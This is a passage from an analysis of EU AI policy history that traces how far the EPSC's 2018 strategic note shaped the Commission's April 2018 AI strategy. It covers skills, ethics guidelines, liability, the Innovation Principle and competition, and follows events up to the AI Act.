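This agreement is weak evidence of influence because these worries are old. Niklas and Dencik, in *European Artificial Intelligence Policy*, found that early European documents on AI, from the 1970s and 1980s, contained fears about the job market, social policy and foreign competition. The Commission also had its own sources. It cited an OECD paper for the view that AI could hit lower-skilled workers hardest, whereas earlier digital technology had mainly automated middle-skilled jobs. To show a shortage of talent, it pointed to at least 350,000 vacancies for specialists in information and communication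 technologies, but that figure covers the whole field and gives little indication of the shortage of AI specialists.

Many of the measures in this part of the communication predated the note. The Commission had launched its New Skills Agenda in 2016, which included a recommendation that member states help adults improve their literacy, numeracy and digital skills. It also had a Digital Education Action Plan, a traineeship scheme for advanced digital skills, and a coalition of companies and other organisations that promoted coding. The EU's structural funds were already providing €27 billion for skills between 2014 and 2020, including €2.3 billion specifically for digital skills.

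Agence Europe reported that the leaked draft also included plans for a study of skills needs, to start by June 2018, and a report, due by the end of the year, with recommendations on how AI and robots would affect the labour market. In the final text, the Commission promised pilot projects to predict what training future jobs will require, and an expert report on the labour market.

Two promises are missing from Agence Europe's account of the draft. One is to retrain people in occupations at risk of automation, with money from the European Social Fund. The Commission attached the retraining to an existing programme in which companies, trade unions, universities and public authorities work out what skills an industry needs. The programme covered the car industry, maritime technology, space, textiles and tourism, with six more sectors to follow. These are not necessarily the industries most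 exposed to AI.

The other is a wider European Globalisation Adjustment Fund. It helped workers who lost their jobs when companies moved production abroad, and the Commission intended to extend it to people who lose their jobs to digitisation and automation. This is the closest the communication comes to the EPSC's call for safety nets. However, the EPSC's summary does not mention the fund, and the Commission had to decide the fund's future anyway for the seven-year budget it was about to propose. The idea may also have been in the draft without Agence Europe reporting it.

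The Commission offered little on ordinary safety nets, such as unemployment benefits and pensions, because national governments run them. It wrote that everyone, including the self-employed, should have access to social protection, and noted that automation might affect how countries pay for it. This is a problem where benefits depend on contributions from wages, but the Commission proposed only "a proper reflection".

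The EPSC later received a formal assignment on AI and the future of work, a study that Juncker commissioned from Michel Servoz, according to SwissCore's *EPSC study*. There is no sign of a similar assignment for the strategy's chapter on jobs.

### The "competitive edge"

The two texts are closest in wording in their sentences on Europe's "competitive edge". Both sentences follow a passage on data protection and begin with "This is where". These similarities alone do not show who copied from whom.

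Shortly before the Commission adopted the communication, EUobserver's *EU in race to set global artificial intelligence ethics standards* (2018) described two drafts of it. In the later one, the Commission wrote that the EU could "leverage its credibility in defending ethical values and fundamental rights" and become a leader in "the international reflection on AI". Bruno Maçães, a former Portuguese minister for Europe, had already mocked this idea in March in Politico's *Europe’s AI delusion*, writing that others could lead on AI while the EU would be better at reflecting on it.

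In both accounts, European values give the EU influence over a debate, and neither mentions a commercial advantage. Maçães's main complaint was that the Commission did not understand the competition with China. A claim that strict data protection gives Europe a competitive edge would have been an even better target for him, so he would probably have quoted it if he had seen it. The Commission may therefore have added the sentence after March, when the drafters could read the published note.

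But the drafters also had other reasons to write more about competitiveness. Maçães counted only two pages on Europe's AI capacity in a 14-page draft, and called the argument "fully defensive". In the final text, the corresponding chapter takes up about six of 19 pages. In its passage on product safety, the Commission argued that European safety standards would give companies a "competitive advantage" and increase consumers' trust. Someone who believed this about safety could easily have applied the same reasoning to privacy without help from the EPSC.

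The wording probably comes from the note or another EPSC text. If so, the EPSC contributed a sentence to the introduction, but none of the Commission's measures depends on that sentence.

### Ethics guidelines and liability rules

The Commission's main promise on ethics was to have draft guidelines by the end of 2018. It had already made this promise on 9 March, more than two weeks before the EPSC published its note, in *Commission kicks off work on marrying cutting-edge technology and ethical standards* (2018), the press release that opened its call for experts.

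The leaked draft instead scheduled an ethics charter for early 2019. The two dates are compatible if the Commission meant a draft in December and a final version soon after. The Commission dropped the word "charter" from the final text, perhaps because it sounds more binding than "guidelines" or could be confused with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

| | Before the EPSC's note | Communication |
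|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Draft guidelines by the end of 2018 (press release of 9 March); charter in early 2019 (leaked draft) | Draft guidelines by the end of 2018 |
| Guidance on product liability | Second quarter of 2019 (leaked draft) | By mid-2019 |
| Report on wider liability questions | Second quarter of 2019 (leaked draft) | By mid-2019, also covering safety |

The Commission relied on the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies for the content of the guidelines, crediting it in three footnotes and naming it as a partner in the drafting. In its *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems*, published on 9 March 2018, the group had called for a common, internationally recognised ethical and legal framework for AI.

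The group started from the philosophical meaning of "autonomy", the capacity to choose one's own rules and goals. It argued that only human beings have this capacity, and that a machine that works without supervision is merely highly automated. The group therefore concluded that people cannot pass moral responsibility to a machine, and that humans must be able to intervene in decisions about other humans. It also asked whether people have a right to know if they are dealing with a person or an AI system. In April the Commission answered that they "should know whether they are communicating with a machine or another human". This match is better evidence of influence than a shared phrase about competitiveness, because it concerns an actual recommendation.

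The Commission named several other sources of inspiration: the Asilomar principles, which AI researchers and others had signed; a draft declaration from Montreal; and ten principles from UNI Global Union, an international trade union federation. It did not list the EPSC's note, although the note's subtitle refers to "human-centric machines". The drafters cited the note in footnote 12 but apparently did not consider it a source on ethics.

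The Commission started from existing law. Under the GDPR, people have a right to meaningful information about the logic of a fully automated decision, and a right not to be subject to such decisions except in certain situations. The EPSC's summary presents data protection mainly as a possible selling point. The Commission also treated it as part of the legal framework for AI, and promised to monitor how well the GDPR worked when applied to AI.

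On liability, the Commission took up Parliament's 2017 concern that robots may behave in ways nobody foresaw. It promised guidance on interpreting the product liability directive and a report on gaps in the liability and safety rules. Both promises were in the leaked draft, with practically the same deadline. The EPSC's summary does not mention liability.

Agence Europe reported on the day of adoption that BEUC, the European consumer organisation, wanted more concrete action on liability and safety. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Policy Brief* summed up the communication as concrete funding for research, clear social goals and "more thinking about everything else". The last phrase fairly describes the part on ethics and law, in which the Commission promised guidelines, guidance, a report, research and a pilot project, but no new rules.

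### Footnote 56 and the Innovation Principle

The Commission cited the EPSC a second time in footnote 56, which is attached to a sentence about whether AI will require changes to general or sector-specific rules. In the footnote, the Commission committed to applying the "Innovation Principle" to any new regulatory proposals on AI. It described the principle as a set of tools and guidelines for ensuring that all its initiatives are "innovation friendly", and linked to a different EPSC strategic note on the subject.

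This citation matters more than the one in footnote 12 because it concerns how officials should write future AI laws. However, the Commission presented the principle as one it already applied to all its initiatives, so it would probably have applied it to AI without the footnote. The footnote also gives no guidance on the difficult case, when a rule that protects people makes innovation harder. The citation does show that the EPSC could affect AI policy through its earlier work on how the Commission makes rules, even if the drafters took nothing from its note on AI.

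### Concentrated power

The communication contains neither the EPSC's warning about concentrated power nor its call to update competition policy. The Commission did warn that AI could widen the gaps between people, regions and industries. But it mentioned the large American and Chinese technology companies only as rivals to catch up with, which invested heavily and had a lot of data. It came closest to competition policy in a footnote on technical standards, which should let different products work together and so help ensure "fair competition".

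The accounts of the drafts do not mention concentrated power either, so the Commission probably left out the EPSC's point from the start rather than cutting it later. Some of the subject belonged to other policy files. Agence Europe reported in March that the Commission would present an initiative on online platforms' relations with their business partners a day after the AI strategy. Still, if the note had guided the drafters, they could at least have mentioned competition policy.

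The EPSC had more success with its request for continuous monitoring of AI's effects on society. The Commission promised to track the uptake of AI, the labour market, and social and legal developments. But such promises are common in Commission strategies, and the EPSC's summary does not specify what to measure.

### From guidelines to a law

On 16 May 2018, three weeks after the Commission adopted the strategy, DG CONNECT's director-general, Roberto Viola, told members of the European Parliament that his department planned no AI legislation before the Juncker Commission's term ended in autumn 2019. Petitjean reports in *Roberto Viola defends Commission's strategy on artificial intelligence to MEPs* that Viola also explained the strategy's "regulatory sandboxes", which would help local regulators bypass legal obligations for the sake of innovation. The ethics guidelines were the main project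 for the time being.

The High-Level Expert Group wrote the ethics guidelines. According to Köszegi, a labour researcher and member of the group, DG CONNECT ran an open selection in spring 2018, and the Commission appointed 52 experts from universities, industry and civil society. The European Commission's *Minutes of the 1st Meeting* (2018) list ten officials from DG CONNECT at the meeting on 27 June, along with others from the departments for research, industry and justice, but nobody from the EPSC. The rapporteur of the European Group on Ethics presented its statement before the experts began to discuss their priorities.

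Virginia Dignum took part in the EPSC's hearing in March, as Delft Design for Values reported, and attended the first meeting of the expert group as a member. She may have carried ideas from one to the other, but the minutes do not attribute remarks to individual members, and a researcher on AI and values was an obvious person for both bodies to invite.

The experts met the Commission's deadline, presenting their draft on 18 December 2018, and received more than 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018). The final version, published in April 2019, has seven requirements, including human oversight, privacy, transparency and accountability. The guidelines are not binding. Klöver and Fanta reported in *No red lines* that industry representatives in the group had deleted the group's non-negotiable ethical principles.

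The April 2018 communication uses the word "human-centric" only once, in a passage about retraining workers. The Commission later used it as the name for its whole approach to AI. In December 2018 it wrote in the annex to the Coordinated Plan that Europe should promote "a human-centric approach in the global context". Four months later it put the word in the title of its next communication on AI, *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), and described the 2018 strategy as being about "human-centric AI" too.

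The EPSC used the word "human-centric" in its note's subtitle in March 2018, so it may have helped to popularise it. But the idea was older. In 2017 the European Economic and Social Committee had called for a "human-in-command" approach, in an opinion by Catelijne Muller, who later joined the expert group. Maçães had complained that the March draft placed "the human" at the centre of AI. The Commission seems more likely to have taken the word from the expert group than from the note, since it adopted the word in a title when presenting the group's guidelines, a year after the EPSC had published.

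In 2019 the Commission also argued that a "brand of human-centric, trustworthy AI" would help European companies compete. Andrus Ansip called ethical AI "a win-win proposition that can become a competitive advantage for Europe", according to *EU unveils ethics guidelines for artificial intelligence* (2019). The EPSC had made a very similar argument a year earlier, and a brand is at least one way ethics might increase sales.

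Agence Europe's *Ethical dimension of artificial intelligence* reported that the Commission had given itself a year to see whether companies would follow the guidelines or whether it needed to regulate. Before the year was up, Ursula von der Leyen, then president-elect, promised legislation on the "human and ethical implications" of AI (Egmont Institute, 2019).

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and traced the policy behind it to the April 2018 strategy. The Act became law in 2024 and applies in stages. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, which had been due to apply in August 2026. In July 2026 CETEP's *Improving Existing EU Policy to Preserve Cognitive Agency* discussed how to improve the Act.
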